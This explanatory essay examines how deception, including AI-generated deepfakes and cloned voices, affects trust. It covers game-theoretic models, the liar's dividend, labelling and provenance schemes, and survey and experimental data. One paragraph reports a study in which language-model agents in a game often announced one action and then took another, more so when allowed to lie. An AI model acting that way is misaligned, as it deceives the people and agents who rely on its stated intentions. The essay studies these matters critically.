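On every network, committed truth-tellers made adaptive agents more deceptive, and committed investigators made them more truthful. Song and colleagues attribute the first effect to committed truth-tellers being easy targets. This is part of the reason, but the scores suggest that truth-tellers encourage deception mainly by making investigation unprofitable. A deceiver gains 0.10 from meeting a truth-teller, while an investigator loses 0.25, so the investigator's loss accounts for more than two-thirds of the advantage that committed truth-tellers give deceivers over investigators.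 People might similarly stop checking information if most of what they saw was accurate, and then be easier to fool.

The largest effects came at intermediate numbers of committed agents, and Song and colleagues suggest that designers should calibrate the number instead of maximising it. The fully connected population gives a reason to doubt this. Once committed truth-tellers exceed 30%, deceivers always score higher than investigators. Investigators should then die out, and with nothing left to stop them, all adaptive agents should become deceivers, who would make up 70% of the population. Once committed investigators exceed 20%, all adaptive agents should become truth-tellers, who would make up 80% of the population.

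These match the reported figures so closely that the percentages may be shares of all 900 agents, even though the paper describes the lattice figure as a share of the adaptive ones. If so, 85.1% on the lattice means nearly all the adaptive agents deceived, and the decline after each peak could come largely from having fewer adaptive agents to count. In the fully connected population, adding investigators beyond 20% would then leave everyone honest, and the only drawback of adding too many would be the expense.

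The scoring rule also complicates the comparison between networks, because an agent's score is the total from all its partners, not the average. Suppose one strategy earns an average of 0.01 more per partner than another. With four partners, the totals differ by 0.04, and an agent copies the better strategy about 60% of the time. With 899 partners, they differ by about 9, and copying is virtually certain. Fully connected agents therefore respond to much smaller advantages per partner, apart from any effect of the network's shape. Totals also matter in the scale-free network, where a deceiver with 50 truth-telling neighbours would score 5 points, compared with at most 0.4 on the lattice, so others would be very likely to copy it. This may help explain why as few as nine committed investigators had such a large effect in the scale-free network.

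Song and colleagues suggest that AI systems which only supply accurate information resemble the committed truth-tellers, while fact-checking and auditing systems resemble the investigators. But the "AI" agents in this model differ from other agents only in their commitment. They have no better memory, reasoning or ability to verify claims. Investigators in the model also never make mistakes, whereas a real AI fact-checker could hallucinate and add falsehoods.

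### Mechanisms and forecasts

Relative scores are a reasonable choice for an election or a war, where the aim is to beat an opponent. They suit phone sales less well, since the seller wants money and doesn't need the customer to do badly. According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception was stable only when agents cared about doing better than others, not when they cared solely about their own payoffs. Relative scores also hide total harm, because two deceivers who mislead each other both get zero, as do two truth-tellers who exchange useful information.

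Agents in the Deceiver's Game also follow one strategy with everyone they meet until they copy another, whereas AI systems can decide case by case. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studies agents built on language models, which announce what they will do next in a game about managing a shared environment. Even without permission to lie, the agents didn't do what they had announced 44% of the time, and this rose to 65% with permission. In most of these cases, an agent announced an attack and then either didn't attack or attacked a different target. Permission had less effect on how often agents promised peace and then attacked.

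The 44% may overstate how often agents meant to mislead, because a mismatch also occurs when an agent sincerely announces an attack and then changes its mind. The experiment does show that the same agent can be accurate in one turn and misleading in the next, which a fixed label such as "deceiver" can't represent.

Agents on Song and colleagues' lattice also cannot stop dealing with a neighbour who deceives them. Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues (2014) found in *Effects of deception in social networks* that lying for personal gain broke their simulated network into increasingly separate parts. People who have been deceived might similarly withdraw from others without becoming deceivers or investigators. A model that counts only strategies would not capture that loss of trust.

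These models can show how a mechanism might work, such as honest agents making it not worthwhile to check for deception. They can't forecast how common deception will become, because nobody has measured the benefits and costs they depend on. In the Deceiver's Game, raising the cost of deception from 0.24 to 0.26 changes the outcome from certain victory for deceivers to a cycle. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest calibrating their model against data on how often people lie, which indicate that a few people tell most of the lies. Researchers could also test the mechanism directly by adding accurate posts to some online communities and active fact-checkers to others, then measuring whether members check fewer claims and whether more of them begin to post false ones.

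## How can false content weaken trust in true content?

In the first section's example, stories about false test reports made users less confident in every coding assistant they couldn't tell apart from the unreliable ones. Fake videos could similarly make viewers less confident in real videos. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis (2020) uses Skyrms's theory of signals to argue that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers.

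*Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains in detail Fallis's comparison of deepfakes to animal mimics. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have similar colouring. Where both live, the colouring is weaker evidence that a snake is venomous. Video of a politician making a gaffe used to be strong evidence that it happened, because such video was unlikely to exist otherwise. *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (Axios, 2019) notes that people trusted video partly because faking it took so much time and money. When fakes are quick and cheap to make, people have less reason to trust any video, including real footage.

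### How much information videos lose

Suppose there are 1,000 rumours about things politicians have said, and half of them are true. If a rumour is true, there is a 95% chance that footage of the remark exists. The table shows what happens if forgers produce footage for 1% or 30% of the false rumours, assuming that viewers can't tell real footage from fake.

| | Fakes for 1% of false rumours | Fakes for 30% of false rumours |
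|---|---|---|
| True rumours with real footage | 475 | 475 |
| False rumours with fake footage | 5 | 150 |
| Probability that a rumour with footage is true | 99% | 76% |
| Probability that a rumour without footage is true | 5% | 7% |

On Skyrms's measure, log₂(posterior / prior), the information that footage carries about a true rumour falls from about 0.98 bits to 0.60 bits. A lack of footage remains almost as informative, because forgers can add fake videos but can't easily stop people from making real ones.

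Fakes reduce trust in surprising claims more than in plausible ones. If only 10% of the rumours were true, footage would raise the probability that a rumour was true to 91% when fakes were rare. When fakes were common, it would raise the probability to only 26%, so viewers would have to treat the rumour as probably false even after watching a video of it.

The rate of faking varies with what a video shows. Harris argues that fakes weaken real footage only if they are convincing and relevant. Most deepfakes are pornographic, for instance, and do little to undermine a video of a politician giving a speech. Footage of a politician using a slur is more vulnerable than footage of the same politician saying a platitude, because hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reports a 2026 estimate by Hany Farid, an expert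 on digital manipulation, that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. That figure can't replace the 30% in the table because it covers content of every kind, and the calculation requires the chance that someone would fake this particular event.

### Losing knowledge without being deceived

A viewer who believes things only when she is at least 90% sure might watch genuine footage of a politician using a slur. When fakes were rare, she would have believed it. Now that they are more common, the footage leaves her only 76% sure, so she suspends judgement. She misses knowledge she would once have gained, even though she has never seen a fake and the video made her more confident of the truth. This resembles the row in Chisholm and Feehan's table where the receiver fails to gain a true belief, but the forgers who caused it may have been trying to steal money from somebody else.

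A viewer might lose knowledge even if she went on believing a genuine video. Philosophers generally hold that a true belief isn't knowledge if it is true by luck. In a standard example, someone drives through an area full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* (Matthews, 2023) argues that deepfakes create a similar risk for people who watch genuine videos online.

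Harris goes further and argues that the fakes don't have to exist. In his example, a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of him using a slur, but they cancel the plan when a genuine one turns up. Someone who believes the genuine video could easily have believed the fake. Harris concludes that the threat to knowledge depends on how likely fakes are to exist in a given environment. He doesn't think the mere ability to make fakes destroys knowledge, since witnesses have always been able to lie and we still learn from them.

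This second kind of loss does not change what the viewer thinks or does. Harris accepts that false beliefs and missing true beliefs arguably matter more in practice, because people act on what they believe, whether or not it qualifies as knowledge.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

We learn most things from what other people tell us, and Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings help keep those people honest. One way they do this is by correcting particular falsehoods. President Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

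The second way is less visible, and Rini considers it more important. People who know that somebody may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it accurately, even if no recording ever appears. She limits this claim to public events, since few people expect to be recorded at home.

Deepfakes could weaken a politician's reason to tell the truth by making voters doubt real footage. Suppose he would gain 14 points by lying but lose 40 if voters were certain that he had lied. There is a 40% chance that someone has footage proving the lie, and his loss is proportional to how confident voters are that the footage is real. If they would be 99% confident, his expected loss is 0.4 × 0.99 × 40, or about 15.8 points, so he does better to tell the truth. If deepfakes reduce their confidence to 76%, his expected loss falls to about 12.2 points, and he does better to lie. In the terms of the Deceiver's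 Game, other people's fakes have lowered his cost of deception.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, disputes Rini's account of why we trust recordings. Rini thinks that watching a video has been rather like seeing the event, because viewers didn't have to rely on anyone's honesty. She argues that deepfakes force viewers to trust whoever made the video, which makes videos of little use for checking what people say. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always relied on other people. Digital photographs have been easy to alter for years, but news photographers who alter them face punishment. He thinks we trust recordings because the people who make and publish them follow rules, much as we trust thermometers because people design and maintain them properly.

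The table supports part of this reply. If newsrooms rejected nine in ten of the 150 fakes, the footage they published would be real about 97% of the time. Habgood-Coote also suggests that sources might check one another, with none serving as a foundation. Two independent recordings of the same remark would raise the probability that it was made from 50% to 91%, and three would raise it to 97%. But a forger can fake several camera angles at once, and a newsroom's rules will do little to reassure viewers who distrust it. When a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian school in February 2026, Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American, according to CBS News. Anyone who can't rule out a fake in such a case has to consider who released the video, and Rini worries about this dependence on the source.

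Habgood-Coote adds that Fallis describes a loss of degree, which doesn't justify talk of losing touch with reality. That is fair, though a difference of degree can be as large as a fall from 91% to 26%. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives but argue, from a richer theory of animal signals, that the threat might still be negligible. The fiddler crabs show how this could be true, since rivals still did best to retreat even though a fifth of the strong-looking claws were bluffs. Similarly, a voter who needs to be only 60% sure can still act on footage that is 76% reliable, but a juror can't, because a conviction requires more certainty than that.

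Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, disputes predictions that deepfakes will cause political chaos. Deepfakes have harmed many women and helped fraudsters, but he finds no evidence that they have significantly disrupted an election, although the technology is already good enough to do so. He suspects that politics already contains so much spin and lying that deepfakes can't make it much worse. If so, deepfakes could do more damage where politics is more truthful. His evidence counts against the claim that deepfakes swing elections, but it has less bearing on Fallis's claim, because video could lose much of its value as evidence without changing who wins.

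### When suspicion helps and when it doesn't

People usually start by believing what they hear or watch, rather than calculating a posterior. This is the idea behind Timothy Levine's *truth-default theory*, which Sarkadi and colleagues used in their public goods model. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) explains that a reason for suspicion can come from the message, its source or the surroundings, and that public discussion of deepfakes may have made people more ready to suspect them.

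Whether this default is sensible depends on how common lies are. Hee Sun Park and Levine express the relationship as a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of messages that are true × proportion of true messages accepted) + (share that are false × proportion of false messages rejected).

Two people can be equally poor at spotting lies even if one is more trusting. A trusting person might accept 90% of true messages and 80% of false ones, while a suspicious person might accept 55% of true messages and 45% of false ones. Both accept true messages only ten percentage points more often than false ones.

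| Share of messages that are false | Trusting person's accuracy | Suspicious person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 27% | 55% |

Suspicion reduces mistakes only when more than half of the messages are false. If 100 of 1,000 messages are false, the trusting person accepts 80 false messages and rejects 90 true ones. The suspicious person accepts 45 false messages, 35 fewer, but rejects 405 true ones, 315 more.

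Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even when one kind does more harm than another. With these numbers, suspicion is worthwhile if believing a false message does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a true one. For the mother in the cloned-voice case, either mistake could be serious. She would do better to hang up and ring her son's usual number, which helps her tell a real call from a fake one instead of making her doubt both.

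Looking harder at a video may not have the same benefit. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos but overestimated their ability. People who do no better than chance accept real and fake videos at the same rate, so if they become more suspicious, they accept fewer of both.

### A market for lemons

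The discussion so far has assumed that the amount of real footage stays the same, but doubt can also reduce the supply of good products. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how this can happen in the used car market. Sellers know which cars are "lemons", or bad cars, but buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars may refuse to sell at that price. When they withdraw, the average quality falls, buyers offer even less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

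Video could follow a similar pattern. Suppose a newsroom would pay £1,000 for footage it knew was real and nothing for a fake, and a careful reporter spends £800 getting the footage. If 99% of footage is real, the newsroom will pay up to £990 and the reporter makes a profit. If only 76% is real, it will pay up to £760 and the reporter loses money. If a fifth of the real footage then disappeared, only 72% of the remaining footage would be real, and the newsroom would pay at most £720.

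The comparison with Akerlof's market has limits. Passers-by who film events for free won't stop because prices have fallen, and newsrooms can pay more to reporters with good records. True content is most likely to be driven out where it is expensive to produce and audiences can't recognise its source. Fallis's argument is about how much viewers should believe the content they see. On Akerlof's argument, there may also be less true content for them to see.

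### The liar's dividend

In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her. He denied it, and she released a recording. According to Rini, Fukuda admitted the voice might sound like his but said he couldn't tell, because he heard his own voice only through his body. The public wasn't convinced, and he soon resigned.

Deepfakes give people in Fukuda's position a better excuse. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The excuse can work even if nobody has forged anything, as long as the audience knows that forgery is possible.

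The earlier figures show why the excuse becomes more valuable as fakes become more common. Suppose innocent politicians always call damaging footage fake, and half of the guilty ones do. When fakes are rare, a denial lowers the probability of guilt only from 99% to 98%. When they are common, it lowers the probability from 76% to 61%. If every guilty politician did the same, a denial would carry no information and the probability would stay at 76%. The guilty would still benefit from the remaining doubt, but an innocent victim of a deepfake could not distinguish himself from them by denying the footage.

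This calculation assumes that voters want to be accurate. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* points out that uncertainty can also encourage motivated reasoning, in which people believe what suits them. A loyal supporter may accept any possible excuse, however improbable.

### What the experiments found

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, summarise five experiments they ran with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether falsely calling a true story misinformation helps a politician. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something embarrassing or insensitive. Some then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One version of the statement emphasised how hard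 it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

The table shows how much these claims raised support for the politician compared with no response, in standard deviations. The text results combine several experiments.

| The politician's false claim | Text | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
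| Opponents are behind the story | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who read a story with no response from the politician said they would not support the politician. When the politician falsely called the story misinformation, between 32% and 34% said this. Members of the other party also became more supportive, so party loyalty can't explain the whole effect.

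Video was harder to dismiss than text, perhaps because people consider it harder to fake, or perhaps because the politician in a video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, while the politician in a text only had to deny the story. Dismissing a video worked only once, just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been unusually strong. Participants were also more familiar with deepfakes by then, as the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% in 2021 to 8% in 2022.

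It isn't certain that the existence of fakes explains the politicians' gains. In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a simple denial was at least as effective as a claim of misinformation, and politicians were denying things long before deepfakes. The false claims of misinformation also didn't consistently make participants less likely to believe the story. Some participants may have believed it and supported the politician for fighting back.

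Grohmann and colleagues later found a clearer effect for video. They showed 182 German-speaking people real footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Both measures in the table use a scale from 1 to 7, and 4 on the second means "undecided".

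| | Apology | Deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The researchers describe this as clear evidence of a liar's dividend for video. It is clear evidence that lying worked better than apologising, but a politician who apologises for being drunk at work also admits to it, which probably lowers their rating by itself. Schiff and colleagues compared claiming that a video was a deepfake with staying silent, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings came from participants thinking the video was fake.

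The ratings after an apology may be more revealing. Even though the first politician had just admitted that the video was real, viewers were on average undecided about whether it was manipulated. Some may have suspected slowed-down sound or other ordinary editing, but a false denial can't have caused their doubts, because they never read one.

### From doubt about a video to distrust of news

Doubt about one video could turn into distrust of news in general. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published early evidence of this in 2020, from an experiment with a synthetic political video. As Grohmann and colleagues describe the finding, exposure to misinformation may not reduce trust directly, but it can leave people uncertain about what is true, which may reduce their trust in news.

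Later experiments give this only partial support. Schiff and colleagues generally found that false claims of misinformation had no effect on trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues also found no effect, but participants who more strongly believed that the genuine video was manipulated tended to trust the media less. The correlation was weak (−0.20), and it may arise because people who already distrust the media are quicker to suspect a fake. Both studies measured trust straight after one or two false claims, so neither could detect an effect that builds up over years.

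### Labels and provenance records

An AI label identifies suspect material by marking it as artificial. A *provenance record* is information attached to a file about where it came from and how people have edited it, which helps viewers identify material that is probably sound. Both affect how viewers should treat unmarked content.

The next table starts with the 475 real and 150 fake videos from the earlier example. It assumes that AI labels also appear by mistake on 4% of real videos, and that forgers attach a false provenance record to 2% of fakes.

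| Arrangement | Videos the viewer is looking at | Real | Fake | Probability that one is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | All | 475 | 150 | 76% |
| Labels on 80% of fakes | Unlabelled | 456 | 30 | 94% |
| Labels on 20% of fakes | Unlabelled | 456 | 120 | 79% |
| Records on 40% of real videos | With a record | 190 | 3 | 98% |
| Records on 40% of real videos | Without a record | 285 | 147 | 66% |
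| Records on 80% of real videos | With a record | 380 | 3 | 99% |
| Records on 80% of real videos | Without a record | 95 | 147 | 39% |

Thorough labelling restores most of the trust that unlabelled videos had lost, but it also makes the 30 fakes that escape labelling more convincing. The danger is greater if labelling is patchy and viewers don't realise it. If labels catch only 20% of fakes but viewers assume they catch 80%, viewers will be 94% confident that an unlabelled video is real, when only 79% of unlabelled videos are. Psychologists have found a related mistake, the *implied truth effect*, in which warnings on some false items make unmarked false items seem more accurate. Fraudsters have good reason to avoid labels, so coverage is likely to be worst for the most harmful fakes.

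Provenance records have the opposite drawback. They make videos that have a record almost as trustworthy as videos were when fakes were rare, but they lower confidence in genuine videos that lack one, and more so as more people adopt the system. At 80% adoption, a viewer should think that a video without a record is probably fake. A witness with an old phone would then have more trouble convincing people, and a politician filmed on that phone could use the missing record to cast doubt on the video. Provenance records could therefore reduce the liar's dividend for professional footage and increase it for amateur footage.

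Viewers may also wrongly think that either kind of mark shows whether content is true. A real video with a false caption needs no AI label and could carry a valid record. An accurate interview could carry an AI label because an editor used AI to remove background noise, and viewers who took the label to mean "false" would wrongly reject the interview.

### Warnings

General warnings about misinformation can make people doubt accurate news too. Grohmann and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which awareness of the threat seemed to spread distrust and reduced the credibility of accurate information. Such a warning may turn the trusting person in the earlier example into the suspicious one, without making anyone better at telling true messages from false ones.

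Unlike general warnings, accurate corrections of particular claims give people a reason to reject those claims without giving them a reason to doubt everything they see. In a further experiment by Schiff and colleagues, fact-checking eliminated the support that politicians had gained by dismissing true reports as misinformation.

A test of any warning or label therefore needs to include true items as well as false ones. If a study used only fakes, the warning would appear to succeed, because the suspicious person rejected 55% of them and the trusting person 20%. The results would not show that the share of true messages people accepted fell from 90% to 55%.

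## Is AI-enabled deception lowering trust in society?

Researchers need surveys that repeat the same question for years to find out whether trust has fallen across a society, because a short experiment can't show this. They also have to decide whom or what to ask about.

| Trust in… | How researchers measure it | Why the answers are hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | They ask whether you can trust most people or need to be careful, or they see whether participants will hand money to a stranger who might keep it | "Most people" could mean neighbours or strangers online |
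| Institutions | They ask how much confidence people have in parliament, the courts or the police | People may be rating whoever is in power |
| News | They ask about the news media in general, or about named outlets | "The media" may bring to mind outlets that the person never uses |
| Online content | They show people real and fake items and count how many of each they accept | Accepting fewer items could reflect better judgement or blanket suspicion |

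These kinds of trust can change independently. The mother in the cloned-voice case might stop answering calls from unknown numbers but still trust her neighbours, the courts and her newspaper. Lower trust can also be more accurate, as when people believe less of what they see on a site full of fakes.

### Trust before and after generative AI

Since 1972 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The table shows the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Most figures come from Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* and two earlier reports, *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* and *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low*.

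| Year | Trust the mass media |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 68% |
| 1997 | 53% |
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2022 | 34% |
| 2023 | 32% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 28% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, after that year's survey. Trust fell by six points in the two years before the release and by six points in the three years after it, so the decline did not speed up. Trust had already reached 32% in 2016, long before most people had heard of generative AI. Gallup treats 36%, 34% and 32% as statistically similar, so small changes mean little. AI may still have contributed to the recent fall, because trust might otherwise have levelled off or recovered, as it did between 2016 and 2020.

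Politics has a much more visible effect. In 2025 only 8% of Republicans trusted the mass media, compared with 51% of Democrats, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025), which links the record gap after 2016 to Donald Trump's election. Supporters of both parties are exposed to the same AI tools, so AI can't easily explain a difference of 43 points. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release, Democrats' trust had fallen by 12 points in a year, while trust among all adults had fallen by two. If AI caused the Democrats' fall, it is unclear why it had so little effect on everyone else.

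Trust in other people began to fall long before AI could have affected it. In the US General Social Survey, the share who said that most people can be trusted dropped from nearly half in the early 1970s to about a third in 2018. Americans' trust in news has also declined, but this decline isn't universal. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, which covers dozens of countries, found that the share of people who trusted most news most of the time stayed at about 40% from 2023 to 2025.

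Some evidence comes from asking people directly what has damaged their trust. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published one such survey result in its annual report. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports that 48% of the public said political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions, though other coverage gives this as 48% of people who were already concerned about misinformation. Under either reading, the result shows what people blame, which may not be the cause. Someone who lost faith in parliament over taxes might still agree that misinformation had played a part. Much political misinformation also doesn't involve AI, and Full Fact warns in the same report that misleading uses of genuine information are more common than outright fabrication.

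### A quarter of fact checks

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (October 2026) reported that 24% of the charity's fact checks involved confirmed or suspected AI content, up from 8% a year earlier. Monthly counts also rose, from four suspected cases in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025, according to Gulf Today.

To study the harm such content might do, Full Fact and the University of Westminster collected 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation for *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*. The pieces circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and included videos, audio, images and false statements from chatbots. The researchers judged that 94 were substantively false or misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. Using a model of harm, they found that 46 of the 112 could cause or contribute to a specific serious consequence, while the rest had little or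 no potential to do so.

The consequences fall into eight fields:

- social unrest and vigilante violence,
- abuse that affects people's health or behaviour,
- financial loss through scams,
- damage to health,
- people's dealings with the police and courts,
- attitudes to climate policy,
- belief in harmful conspiracy theories, and
- wider social and political attitudes.

These are judgements about what the content could do. The report argues that more than four in five items gave the public another reason to distrust information, but it doesn't show that anyone's trust fell. A successful fake may have no immediate effect on trust, because people who believe it don't know they've been deceived. They may become more suspicious only when they find out.

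The 24% also doesn't measure how common AI fakes are, because fact-checkers don't pick posts at random. Full Fact finds claims through suggestions from the public and its own monitoring software, and reviews posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads through a programme run by Meta. Its staff can check only a small fraction of what circulates. Suppose there are 10,000 false posts, of which 300 use AI. If fact-checkers examine 1% of the ordinary posts and 3% of the AI posts, they will publish 97 checks of ordinary posts and nine of AI posts, so AI posts will make up about 8% of their checks. If they become more interested in AI and examine 10% of the AI posts, that share will rise to about 24%, even though the number of AI posts hasn't changed.

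The real increase probably reflects both more fakes and more attention to them. The Usher Institute's *False and Misleading Information*, which introduces an evidence review for the UK Government Office for Science, says that false information is becoming more widespread and that AI is intensifying it. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of training people to recognise AI-generated disinformation, cites 2022 research showing that people come across misinformation less often than commonly assumed. Both could be right, since misinformation can grow quickly and still be a small part of what people see.

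### The May 2026 elections

Full Fact saw "relatively few signs" that deepfakes were gaining traction during the UK's 2024 general election campaign, according to Press Gazette's *Politicians' claims rather than AI fakes have kept UK election fact-checkers busy*. AI images were easier to find when Scotland, Wales and many parts of England voted in May 2026. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) describes a fake image of a Reform UK MP and a fake video of voters in the street. An independent candidate in Glasgow shared AI videos of himself apparently meeting voters and speaking at rallies. He had labelled them "illustrative" and told Full Fact the events weren't real.

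The case most relevant to trust involved a genuine photograph of John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party. The party edited it to make a billboard behind him clearer, but the editing left distortions, and some social media users asked whether AI had made the whole image. The photograph became less convincing even though nobody had faked the event or falsely denied it. This is the loss of evidence that Fallis predicted, on a very small scale.

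Yet Full Fact's biggest investigation of the campaign was about bar charts in local election leaflets. More than a dozen leaflets contained misleading, unsourced or poorly supported claims about how people were likely to vote. Some used cherry-picked data, much as the selective advert leaves out the unreliable screen. Parties have printed such charts for well over a decade, so voters who distrust leaflets have reasons that predate AI.

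Individual fakes can still cause trouble. In October 2025, a fake video used a clone of Conservative politician George Freeman's voice to announce that he had joined Reform UK. Luck's *Democracy in the age of deepfakes* reports that police told Freeman the video wasn't illegal, and that he warned such material could seriously distort democracy. His case shows that politicians may have little legal protection against such fakes, but it doesn't show that the video changed any votes.

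Fakes can also flatter politicians. Full Fact's *Revealed* counted more than 380,000 reactions to just over 100 Facebook posts that told invented, mostly heartwarming stories about British politicians, usually with AI images. The profiles running the pages appeared to be based mainly in Vietnam. One post claimed that Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, and his partner had bought a failing animal shelter and rescued 47 dogs. It drew 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions, and one commenter predicted that many people would vote for someone so compassionate.

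A reaction doesn't prove that someone was deceived, and many commenters recognised the posts as fakes. But people who believed them may have trusted the politician more, so a survey taken that week could have recorded a rise in trust. Trust might then have fallen only if people learned that the story was false.

### Fraud and the surveys that measure it

Fraud is the clearest direct harm, since scammers can use a cloned voice to steal a family's savings whether or not this changes anyone's opinion of society. How often it happens is much harder to establish. Many widely quoted figures come from surveys by companies that sell security software, which have a commercial reason to publish alarming numbers and may choose questions or samples that produce them.

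Even an honest survey would have trouble measuring how many people have received cloned-voice calls, because people often can't tell whether a caller used AI. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have received such a call. Eight of them recognise it, and the survey misses the other two, who still think they spoke to a relative. If 5% of the remaining 990 wrongly think they have received a cloned-voice call, perhaps after an ordinary scam on a bad line, about 58 people will report one, and about 50 of them will be mistaken. The survey will put the rate at nearly 6%, when it is actually 1%.

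Police and bank records are better evidence of losses, but a victim who reports a caller who sounded like her son may not know whether software produced the voice. Investigators would need recordings or evidence from the fraudsters' computers to find out. Without such evidence, a rise in reported fraud could reflect cheaper AI, more stolen personal data or a greater willingness to report.

The number of frauds doesn't show whether they have lowered trust. A family that agrees on a password for emergencies has become more careful about phone calls, but its members may trust other people as much as before. If they stop answering calls from hospitals or refuse to help a stranger, the fraud has done wider damage.

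### Are the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are exaggerated. They consider whether AI might make the problem worse by increasing the quantity of false content, improving its quality, or tailoring it to individuals.

On quantity, they reply that more false content won't necessarily reach more people, because attention is limited and demand for misinformation comes largely from people who already want it. The Facebook stories show that cheap AI content can find an audience, but not whether that audience would otherwise have read true stories or other invented ones.

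On quality, they point out that people could already make convincing fakes with ordinary tools. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) supports this for text. Participants rated their trust in fake news articles about climate, gender and vaccines, some written by people and some by AI. On the whole they trusted both equally, though they trusted AI articles against vaccines more than human ones. The argument is weaker for voices, because a fraudster could always write a message claiming to be someone's son, but few could imitate the son on the phone. AI fakes that are no more convincing than human ones can still matter if they cost far less to produce, because in the earlier calculation the value of real footage fell with the number of fakes, not with how persuasive each one was.

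Simon and colleagues also doubt that tailoring messages to individuals would make them much more persuasive. The 2026 finding that AI systems out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters makes it harder to argue that AI adds little to persuasion generally. But the people they persuaded had agreed to a conversation. A propagandist first has to get people's attention, which is part of Simon and colleagues' argument.

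Their case is stronger against the prediction that AI will convince large numbers of people of false things than against the worry that people will doubt true things. That doubt can arise even if people rarely see a fake. *Echoes of Doubt* notes that public concern about false information is relatively high and suggests that generative AI may increase this concern, which could affect political participation and trust in democratic institutions. If so, public concern could lower trust even where there has been little deception.

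### A newspaper's experiment with its own readers

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested the effect of awareness of AI misinformation with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, about 94% of them subscribers, took one of two randomly assigned online quizzes.

One group of readers saw three pairs of pictures, each containing a real photograph and an AI-generated one, and tried to identify the artificial one. The other group saw real pictures and guessed which countries they came from. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88% of the geography questions. Each AI question offered four answers (left, right, both or neither), so random guesses would have been right 25% of the time.

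The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust, rated on a scale up to 3, in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about.

| Outlet or platform | Trust after the geography quiz | Change with the AI quiz | Change as a share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
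| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

These changes are small. The July 2026 slides report an overall fall of 0.05 standard deviations, while Campante and colleagues' earlier abstract reports 0.1. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the least trusted sources lost the largest share of their initial trust.

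Readers who had taken the AI quiz made about 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper over the next three days, though the effect shrank and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero after five days. The effect on retention lasted longer. After five months, about 3% of subscribers in the AI group had cancelled, compared with about 4% in the other group. The researchers estimate that keeping the extra subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

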